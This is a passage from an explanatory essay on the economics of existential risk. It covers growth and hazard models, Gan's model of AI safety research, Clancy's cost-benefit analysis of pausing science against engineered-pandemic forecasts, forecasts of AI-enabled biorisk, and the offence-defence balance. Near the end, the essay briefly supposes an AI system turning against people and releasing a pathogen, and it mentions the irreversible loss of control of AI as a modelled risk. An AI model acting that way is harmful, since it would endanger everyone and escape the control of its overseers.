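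Survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough, and whether it does depends on γ. The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more against the extra danger. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. The expected harm is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation's future.

When γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so the value of the future levels off, while the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more shrinks towards zero. To keep that benefit in balance with the risk to the future, the planner must make the hazard shrink at the same rate. With γ = 1.5, each quadrupling of consumption halves the hazard, and because consumption grows exponentially, cumulative risk stays finite.

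Catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or less. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow to prevent it. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard settles above zero, and growth can also bring catastrophe closer. For example, a poor society with a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year would last 10,000 years on average if it did not grow, but faster growth might quickly raise the hazard to a much higher permanent level.

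Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ and cite several studies that support a value above 1. Economists infer such values from how people work, save and invest at their actual incomes, but the survival result depends on what people would want at incomes many times higher, for which there is no data.

It is also a little strange that humanity's survival should depend on this number, but it is sensible to ask the underlying question of whether people who already have a great deal will keep taking risks to get more.

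### A simulated history

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is its 75th year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year to match Stern's figure. They chose the other parameters so that the hazard would peak about 25 years from now, and the resulting peak is roughly 0.17 per cent a year. The chance of survival from the present onwards is about 65 per cent.

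They then suppose that technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years. Society skips the decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.12 per cent a year, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011. The chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, to 65.7 per cent. That is a small gain for ten years of progress, but a large one if survival would bring a long future.

Neither figure is a forecast, because both would change a great deal if the true hazard today were 0.01 or 1 per cent, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the timing of the peak partly to make the graph clear. The simulation is more useful for showing how demanding the conditions for survival are. With these parameters, catastrophe can become certain even if technology keeps advancing. If technology grew only as a fixed power of time, that power would have to be greater than 5 for there to be any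 chance of survival.

The simple model also implausibly has the planner spend nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, whereas real societies began spending while the danger was still rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can fix this by assuming that the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, which smooths the curve and barely changes its long-run behaviour.

In another variant, society protects each unit of production with several independent safeguards, and a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. If each safeguard fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. Reducing risk by a given amount then takes much less spending. With γ at 1.5 and growth at 2 per cent, the hazard eventually falls by 1 per cent a year, compared with 0.4 per cent in the main model. However, real safeguards often fail together. For example, a flood that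 cuts a laboratory's power may also disable its alarms.

### Growth as a route to strict regulation

Some readers have taken the paper as an argument for letting technology advance unrestrained. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post that calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", uses the paper to support the view that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". The post accepts targeted regulation, but its headline goes well beyond the model, in which the speed-up applies to technology as a whole, not AI in particular.

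It also leaves out how much the planner regulates. In the long run of the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent, because the planner keeps reducing the share of potential consumption that she allows. Within about 60 years of the peak, people are giving up more than half of what they could consume, though they are still richer than their grandparents. For some other hazard functions, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best policy stops consumption growth altogether while technology continues to advance, and they remark that this is compatible with calls for an "end to growth".

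The paper's first caveat is that its results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since growth reduces risk largely by leading to strict regulation sooner. If the planner never acted, x would stay at 1 and the hazard would rise forever. The model therefore does not support the idea that markets or professions would reduce the risk on their own.

Growth may not be the best way to get a safer policy, because the planner also becomes stricter if she cares more about the future. With the simulation's parameters, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard late in the curve by about 13 per cent, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by about 43 per cent. Growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3, so in this model it is usually better to make a government more far-sighted than to make it richer.

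### Many governments instead of one planner

No such planner exists. The world has about two hundred governments, each tempted to let the others pay for safety. A rough extension of the formula suggests how much this matters. Suppose ten equal countries each control a tenth of the hazard and count only their own losses, so that each considers only a tenth of the benefit the planner would. With the simulation's parameters, free-riding delays the hazard's peak and makes the hazard late in the curve about six times as high as under the planner. The hazard still falls at the same yearly rate, because each country becomes more willing to pay for safety as it grows richer.

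Rivalry between states could keep risk high even as people grow richer. In an online discussion of the early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the level of consumption is not the key variable when states fear one another. A government that fears conquest can have reason to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich its people are. Wealth makes people less eager to consume more, but it gives them no reason to fear defeat less, and it can pay for more weapons. The American and Soviet arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads while both countries were getting richer, and shrank after relations between them improved.

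This seems to be the most serious objection to using the model as a guide to the real world. It shows that the mechanism by which growth is supposed to lower risk may not operate for military technologies, or for civilian ones that governments treat as military, though it doesn't show that growth raises risk. Growiec and Prettner make a related reservation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They accept the Kuznets curve unless some force, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it, but their own calculations use hazard rates that never fall. In one version, the hazard rises by an equal step each time consumption doubles, and in another it rises towards a fixed maximum.

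Even without rivalry, governments may do far less than the planner would. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade is 1.85 per cent, and that $400 billion of well-chosen spending in that decade would cut it by at least 0.1 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would take about 0.06 per cent of the world's consumption and reduce the risk by about 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more even if they discount the future in the conventional way.

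The $400 billion comes to $40 billion a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, one four-hundredth of that amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure probably greatly underestimates the real sacrifice. It leaves out consumption that people forgo because of regulation, and work against smaller disasters, much of which also reduces the chance of the largest ones. The 1.85 per cent also comes from Ord's educated guesses, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

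Other economists reach a similar conclusion without giving any weight to future generations. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones about AI. In some of Jones's cases, people who care only about those now alive should spend 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, and in his main case they should spend more than 8 per cent. Jones compares this with the roughly 4 per cent of GDP that he estimates was worth spending to limit deaths from COVID.

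Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that when policy is this far from the best one, faster growth might reduce risk less, or even increase it. The effect probably depends less on how strict governments are today than on what makes them stricter. If they demand more safety as their people grow richer, faster growth still brings the strict period forward, even if they always demand too little. If they tighten rules only as fast as officials can negotiate and voters change their minds, this is closer to the earlier example in which the safety factor depends on calendar time, and faster technology can remove any chance of survival.

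The rise in health and regulation spending that Clancy describes is consistent with a response to growing wealth. But most of that spending protects people from hazards they can see, and the benefits go largely to those who pay, so it is weak evidence of how much governments would spend on a danger that has never occurred and threatens everyone equally.

### Danger from making discoveries

So far the danger has come from having a technology. Transition risk comes from developing one, and for this Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the formula:

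δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how sharply the hazard rises when progress speeds up. If progress is twice as fast, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high, but society makes the same progress in half the time. The total risk from that progress therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1) if policy stays the same. It falls to about 71 per cent of its original level when ζ = 0.5, stays the same when ζ = 1, and doubles when ζ = 2. Risk might double this way if society ran so many new experiments at once that it had no time to learn from the first before starting the next.

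Jones used the middle case in 2016, in what he called a "Russian roulette" model, where each advance has a small chance of killing everybody. Ten advances carry the same total risk whether they happen in a day or a century. Changing the speed of progress therefore doesn't affect whether humanity survives, but stopping does, because the risk comes only from new advances.

When γ is above 1, the planner in Jones's model eventually stops, because a little more consumption is no longer worth the added risk of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a formula for this point. With their parameters, if progress at 2 per cent a year carries a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the planner would stop once consumption was about 13 times today's level, after about 130 years. The chance of a catastrophe by then would be about 12 per cent. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, she should already have stopped,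 when consumption was less than half of today's level.

Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. According to the summary in Faster, please!, even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction for sufficiently cautious people. The exception is AI that helps people live longer, which can justify the risk because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

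Trammell and Aschenbrenner show, however, that the advice to stop holds only when ζ is exactly 1. If ζ is even slightly higher, very slow progress carries almost no risk per invention, so it is better than stopping. If ζ is slightly lower, a sufficiently fast leap carries almost no risk, which is also better than stopping. Both conclusions depend on extreme speeds at which there is no reason to trust the formula.

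Faster progress looks better when there is safety policy. With the simulation's β and γ, a brief speed-up after the planner has begun to cut x reduces cumulative risk for any ζ below 5. Before she has begun, the threshold is only 1. The large difference comes from an assumption that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time, so society has to make that sacrifice twice if two dangerous experiments happen in different years but only once if they happen together.

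Some protection does work like this. A city that monitors its wastewater for new diseases can cover ten laboratories as easily as one, but each laboratory needs its own sealed rooms and protective suits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates the saving and that their paper is in no sense a thorough study of growth and transition risk. They show that speed can either raise or lower this kind of risk.

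### The safest speed

The December 2025 revision combines the two kinds of risk. In a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then lowers state risk and raises transition risk. The growth rate that minimises total risk may therefore be finite, but it is above zero if there is any state risk.

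As an invented example, suppose a stretch of progress takes 40 years at the present speed and carries a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose also that its transition risk totals 0.01 at that speed, and that ζ is 2, so this total doubles when the speed doubles.

| Speed of progress | Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 80 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
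| Present speed | 40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Twice the present speed | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Four times the present speed | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With a transition risk of 0.01 at the present growth rate, the safest choice is to double that rate, but if the risk were 0.16, the safest choice would be to halve it. The safest growth rate is above zero in both cases, so we can't tell from that result which case describes the world.

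Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their abstract that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between the two. Finding out whether the world is above or below that rate would require measuring state and transition risk separately, and nobody has done that for any of the technologies concerned.

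The model also assumes that the alternative to growth is a complete stop, with everything else frozen too. Real governments could slow the development of dangerous technologies while dismantling weapons and expanding disease monitoring, which would lower state risk during the pause. The value of a pause depends on how quickly people can use the extra time to build protection.

### When the value of safety research is unknown

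In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model around that uncertainty. An AI company divides its growing computing power among serving customers, making its AI models more capable and making them safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner gets protection as soon as she gives up consumption, but Gan's company has to accumulate safety knowledge, which takes time. Each new piece of knowledge reduces the hazard from all later AI models, and nobody knows in advance how much protection a month of research will produce.

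The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during those months, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure is a judgement, so the model's results are conditional on it.

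A regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 per cent, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the hazard almost six times.

In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Reaching the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the company has 30 months before the deadline. If safety research were half as productive, reaching the ceiling would take more than 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any rule. To keep both, safety research must be at least 57 per cent as productive as in the main scenario, and in practice more than that, because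 the company also needs computing power to develop its models.

Under one policy that comes close to the minimum, the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Since computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for that path instead of half, and can use the rest to keep producing safety knowledge. The company keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least about 21 per cent more productive than the minimum any policy would need. At that productivity, putting all the spare computing power into safety leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

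If safety research turns out to be as productive as in the main scenario, the company can keep both promises with a much smaller loss to customers. It can spend 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose only 4.1 per cent. The regulator could therefore reduce customers' losses considerably by finding out early how productive the research is.

Gan also disagrees with the growth models in which society puts off spending on safety until it is rich. In the companion paper on who should pay for safety research, Gan finds that a company should do more of this research early, relative to the services it provides to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger, which in this model ends after a fixed series of advances. The rate of learning also depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, so waiting for more computing power doesn't speed up learning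 if the share stays the same. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the dangerous period, early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

Gan's model has one company and one regulator, and it represents the rival only as a deadline. The ceiling also requires outside assessors to estimate the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A fixed share of computing power for safety would be easier to check, but the regulator could no longer guarantee how much risk would remain. Either way, the regulator has to write the rule before learning how well the research works.

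## Weighing the benefits of science against forecast catastrophes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard rate from Stern's assumption and asked how growth would change it. In a 2024 report, Clancy, then an economist at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether a year of science does more good than harm. He started with forecasts of engineered pandemics instead, and weighed them against the gains in income and health that science has brought.

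### A year without science

Clancy imagines that everyone stops doing science for a year and then starts again. Companies can still invent things using existing knowledge, so progress slows but doesn't stop. The benefit is a one-year delay to the time of perils, which in his model begins when biology is advanced enough for small groups to engineer pandemics. He assumes this is about 15 years away without the pause.

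Later generations would bear most of the losses from the pause. Clancy estimates that it would reduce technology-driven growth from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent for one year, leaving people 0.25 per cent poorer in every later year. Progress in life expectancy would fall about seven months behind. The losses would appear slowly, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus could spread worldwide in weeks, so in this model the dangers of science arrive before its benefits.

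Clancy counts everyone's well-being equally but gives less weight to distant years. He assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, most likely because of AI, that past trends become useless for judging a policy.

He illustrates the calculation with a parent who can delay the time of perils by a year, just before a child is born. The delay spares the child one year of an added risk of death, d. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the expected loss from that year of risk is 2d lifetimes. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. Science is therefore worth the risk if 2d is less than 0.386 per cent, or d is below about 0.19 per cent a year.

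### The return if civilisation survives

The full model compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In Clancy's preferred version, the dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good if there is no time of perils, 68 times as much with the superforecasters' estimates of the danger, and 48 times as much with the biology experts' estimates.

Continuing science and pausing it are equally good when the time of perils adds about 0.13 per cent a year to everyone's risk of death. In today's population that is about 10.5 million deaths a year, roughly as many as *The Economist* estimated that Covid caused in 2021. The experts' forecasts imply an average of about 3 million deaths a year, and the superforecasters' about 170,000. On either group's forecasts, continuing science is therefore better than pausing it, as long as civilisation always recovers.

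The size of the return is much less certain than its sign. A simpler version of the model, in which a setback to health permanently slows population growth, gives a return of 331 without the time of perils, but its break-even risk is only slightly higher, at 0.15 per cent. *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's post about an earlier version of the report, gave a preferred return of 220 and a break-even risk of 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. He now prefers a return of about 60.

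### When extinction is possible

The answer changes when Clancy allows for pandemics that end civilisation. He measures the value of the long-run future in years of present-day welfare, each equal to a year of life for everyone now alive.

By his calculation, using the superforecasters' estimates, a year of science is worth about 3 per cent of one such unit, or 11 days. It also adds a year to the time of perils, with a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction. The benefit and the risk balance if the future is worth 0.03 × 625,000, or about 19,000 years of present-day welfare. With the experts' estimates, the chance of extinction is 1 in 4,375, about 140 times as high, and the future has to be worth only about 95 years.

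| | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

How much the future is worth depends heavily on the discount rate. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1 per cent a year, the future is worth 19,000 years at a discount rate of 0.05 per cent and 95 years at 1.4 per cent. Clancy compares these with two other rates. At 0.2 per cent, from an earlier Open Philanthropy report, the future is worth roughly 1,750 years. At 1.1 per cent, from the US government's guidance for very long-run decisions, it is worth roughly 130 years. At both of these rates, the experts' forecasts favour a pause and the superforecasters' forecasts favour science.

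Some readers of Clancy's post thought even the higher threshold was low. One pointed out that if people settled space and became 10,000 times as numerous, ten years of that future would be worth 100,000 years at today's population. Clancy acknowledges in the report that even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could outweigh everything else for someone who doesn't discount the future.

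The same discussion included an objection to discounting at a constant rate. At 1 per cent a year, people 10,000 years ago should have accepted the loss of all present civilisation for a slightly better meal. Others replied that those people could not have known how their choices would affect us, and that the discount rate reflects this ignorance. The reply works better for income than for extinction, since we don't need a detailed forecast of the year 12000 to know that nobody would be alive then if humanity had died out.

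### The people behind the forecasts

Clancy's forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 169 people took part: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds. The two groups still disagreed at the end, with superforecasters giving a major engineered pandemic a median probability of 4 per cent and experts 10.25 per cent.

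The extinction forecasts were much less well supported. The organisers worried that discussing how to kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament and did not request written reasons. Seven of the biology experts and 73 superforecasters completed the later survey. The median chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1 per cent among the experts and 0.01 per cent among the superforecasters. Clancy's conversion to yearly risks widens this gap from 100-fold to about 140-fold. Whether a year of the world's science is judged to be worth its risks can therefore depend on the median answer of seven people, from a group the organisers had recruited partly for its interest in existential risk.

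The experts' median forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave an 8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity by then. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the questions, or may have been thinking of other routes to disaster, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

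Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7 per cent. Some participants also seem to have been pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance of a huge natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, while the least worried third gave 0.01 per cent, even though AI doesn't make such an impact more likely. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more inclined to become experts on catastrophe.

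He also cites a 2014 project whose experts' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Apparently there was one. This is very weak evidence, because even if the expected number was 2.75, there would have been about a 24 per cent chance of one attack or none.

### How the early questions turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The results, reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, give little support to Clancy's preference. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-term risks.

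Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The two groups didn't underestimate progress in every field, since both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

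The errors in forecasting AI matter for Clancy's analysis because much of the worry about engineered pandemics is that AI will give amateurs skills that used to take years to learn. AI progress also surprised the superforecasters, whose low estimates he prefers, more than it surprised the other group. Their error doesn't show that their pandemic forecasts are too low, but it does mean those forecasts assumed slower AI progress than has occurred.

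Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group medians, which Clancy uses, were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but they didn't beat the trend rule either. Neither rule helps much in forecasting a kind of pandemic that has never happened.

### Racing to safety

In the version of Clancy's model described so far, the time of perils ends only when something outside the model transforms the world. Clancy also considers whether science itself might end the danger, which would make faster science safer for much the same reason as in the growth models.

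His evidence is that researchers respond to threats. The US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, tends to spend more on diseases that kill more people, although it has no official policy of doing so. Legislators respond to lobbyists, scientists propose projects, and grant managers choose among them. Funding for the agency's infectious disease institute rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s when officials feared bioterrorism. In 2020, scientists started even more clinical trials on Covid than would be expected from its potential death toll, and about 5 per cent of new academic papers after May that year were about the disease.

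This looks a lot like self-balancing because nobody directed the overall response, though taxpayers funded much of it. It is stronger evidence that people responded than that their response worked. Clancy also expects the fastest response to follow a warning, such as an engineered pandemic that most people survive.

The tournament forecasts fit the idea that danger will rise and then fall. After Clancy adjusts for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe transforms the world first, the experts' estimate of the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity is 0.18 per cent before 2030, 0.41 per cent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.13 per cent after that. The superforecasters' figures barely change, from 0.04 to 0.06 and then 0.05 per cent. He regards the pattern as weak evidence because individual forecasts varied widely.

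In another part of the report, the time of perils has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, so it lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early adds about 2 per cent to the time people spend in danger. To compensate, that year of science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2 per cent for the whole period. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26 per cent. Faster science in general would therefore fall well short unless it also ended the danger sooner, as he hopes it might. Research aimed directly at defences could reduce the risk by more.

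Clancy gives the experts a 25 per cent chance of being right about the danger. If they are, he sees a 50 per cent chance that the danger requires new science, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science can't shorten the period of danger. Multiplying these gives about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

That may be enough to matter. A 6.25 per cent chance of a 1 in 4,375 yearly risk is a yearly risk of about 1 in 70,000. If faster science brought no extra safety in the other cases, a pause would be better whenever the future was worth more than about 2,000 years of present-day welfare. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, the future is worth not much less than that. Clancy declines to do such a sum because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. His distrust is reasonable, but it means that his 94 per cent confidence can't settle the question.

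Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk separately, with different policies for each, much as a government might cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. In April 2026, he estimated in his newsletter, *What's New Under the Sun*, that a one-year, 5 per cent boost to American technological progress would be worth about $1.2 trillion. This rough figure is the sum of $765 billion in income and $479 billion in health benefits, with nothing subtracted for catastrophes. Leaving them out is consistent with his advice, provided that someone is working on the risks.

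### Forecasts that take account of newer AI

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a much smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

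Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks.

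The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5 per cent now, because the experts gave that figure for a situation most of them thought was years away. If they had learned that it had already arrived, they might have decided that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had assumed. Answering questions about experiments is also easier than growing a virus. Ten years without such an epidemic would not show which figure is right, because the chance of that is 97 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

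*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a separate estimate for lone attackers. It assumes that AI helps with planning an attack and raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That would be a serious harm, but if extinction is impossible, Clancy's model favours a pause only at a death toll more than 800 times as high. The estimates are higher if AI also helps attackers discover new viruses.

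The case for pausing science as a whole is weaker if AI is what makes these attacks possible. Clancy considers the possibility that scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge and attackers lack only the skill to use it. Pausing biology for a year would then not delay the attacks, so in his model science is worth funding however dangerous the period is. Slowing the spread of the skill, or making the materials harder to get, could still help.

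Williams and colleagues asked experts about such measures. The median expert estimated that the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Safeguards would lower the risk to 0.4 per cent, removing almost nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. They included measures to stop users bypassing an AI model's restrictions, and a requirement that developers keep their most advanced models private, since anyone who can download a model can try to remove its restrictions. Major economies would also require DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

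Two of these safeguards depend on governments making rules, and the experts were guessing how well the whole package would work. But the same experts estimated the risk with and without the safeguards, so general pessimism would raise both figures, which makes the estimated reduction somewhat more trustworthy than either figure alone.

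## Whether defence catches up with attack

Attackers would look for ways round the safeguards that Williams and colleagues asked about, and defenders would then have to improve those safeguards. The outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easily an attacker can do damage compared with how easily a defender can prevent it. In a common online argument, one person warns that AI will help anyone make a bioweapon and another replies that it will also help people make the vaccine, but both are guessing about this balance.

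### Six centuries of war deaths

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that the balance between attack and defence has been stable through one technological revolution after another. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have not overrun the internet, and no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberwar. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. Tabarrok's broadest evidence is the share of people who died in wars each year from 1400 to 2013. This share varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

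He tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. If a new technology makes attacking easier, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so the balance of power may barely change.

War deaths are a poor measure of the offence–defence balance, though. Machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, which led to years of slaughter. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart adds that cannons made castles obsolete and tanks helped attackers, so technology seems to shift the balance even if the death rate doesn't show it. Territory might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than any four groups could have held in prehistory, which suggests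 strong attackers have often won.

A stable average would also not help people who lost during an exception. Another commenter estimates that better logistics gave the Mongols an advantage for about 60 years. Their enemies' descendants eventually caught up, but only after the Mongols had destroyed cities. If the danger is extinction, one such period is enough to leave no descendants who could catch up.

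The record also provides little evidence about weapons that nobody has wanted to use. The writer gwern points out in the same discussion that governments could build nuclear bombs far larger than any that now exist, or bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity. Normal leaders have no use for them, since they would suffer the effects too. At most about ten governments have ever had that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a larger and stranger group of people would do.

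Tabarrok's explanation fails in the case that worries Bostrom most. Wei Dai and David Manheim both object that a person who wants to kill everyone with a pathogen isn't also a defender. The same could be true of an AI system that turned against people, since it wouldn't need protection from a poison that only harms living things. If the balance has stayed stable because attackers also needed to defend themselves, there is more reason to worry about attackers who don't need to.

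### The more there is to lose

In 2024 Tabarrok added an economic argument, that people buy more protection as a threat grows. Nineteenth-century assassins had to get close to a president because their guns were inaccurate. When rifles became accurate, the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Tabarrok thinks forecasts of disaster often overlook such responses, just as forecasts of collapse when oil ran short overlooked the substitutes that people would buy as the price rose.

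His argument implies an upper limit on the harm. Suppose drones costing $10,000 can sink an aircraft carrier worth $10 billion. The navy would pay for any effective defence costing less than $10 billion rather than lose the ship. It therefore loses at most the value of the carrier or the cost of the cheapest defence that works, whichever is smaller. As the value at risk rises, more kinds of defence become worth buying, so the balance between attack and defence partly corrects itself.

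This is a good reason to distrust a forecast in which attackers improve and nobody else adapts, but it doesn't make the adjustment painless. The economist Cunningham, in notes on theories of attack and defence, illustrates Tabarrok's point with killer drones that cause people to go outside less. People would be safer than if they hadn't changed their behaviour, but worse off than if nobody had invented the drones.

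The argument also holds only if a defence exists, is ready in time, and protects somebody who stands to lose enough to pay for it. The navy meets the last condition because it owns the whole carrier. Suppose instead that an attack would cost each of a million people $1,000, and that $10 million would prevent it. Together they would lose $1 billion, so the defence is worth a hundred times its price. But none of them would pay more than $1,000 for it, and each would prefer the others to pay, so nobody builds the defence unless they can pool their money.

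If the same attack threatened a billion people, the total loss would be a thousand times as large, but no individual would be willing to pay more than before. Tabarrok's mechanism depends on spending rising with the stakes. Spending does not rise this way when the victims are scattered, and victims are most scattered in the largest catastrophes.

Something like this has happened among users of Ethereum, a network for digital money and contracts. Volunteers run an emergency line called SEAL 911, which passes messages from people whose accounts are under attack to security experts. The Defiant's *The DAO Returns* says that everyone praises this kind of public good but almost nobody funds it consistently. People who use the line have often just lost their money, and those who haven't yet needed it have little reason to pay.

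Security Alliance's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) describes a new plan to spend more than 70,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, on the network's security. But the money was left over from an investment fund that a hacker robbed in 2016, rather than raised collectively by the people at risk.

### What happens when both sides try harder

Tabarrok's mechanism concerns how much defenders spend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens if attackers and defenders both increase their spending in the same proportion. In two quite different cases, they find that the extra spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

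One case is an invasion across a long border. With small armies, the defender has to leave gaps, and the attacker can gather its troops at one of them. If both armies are somewhat larger, the attacker can send more troops through the gap. But only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place, so a large enough defending army can fill the whole border to that limit. Attackers usually need a local advantage of about three to one, so they then can't break through anywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason France didn't extend its fortifications along the Belgian border.

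The other case is the search for flaws in software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. If the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders independently find D, the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D) / N.

With 100 flaws, and with each side finding any given flaw with probability p, this becomes 100 × p × (1 − p).

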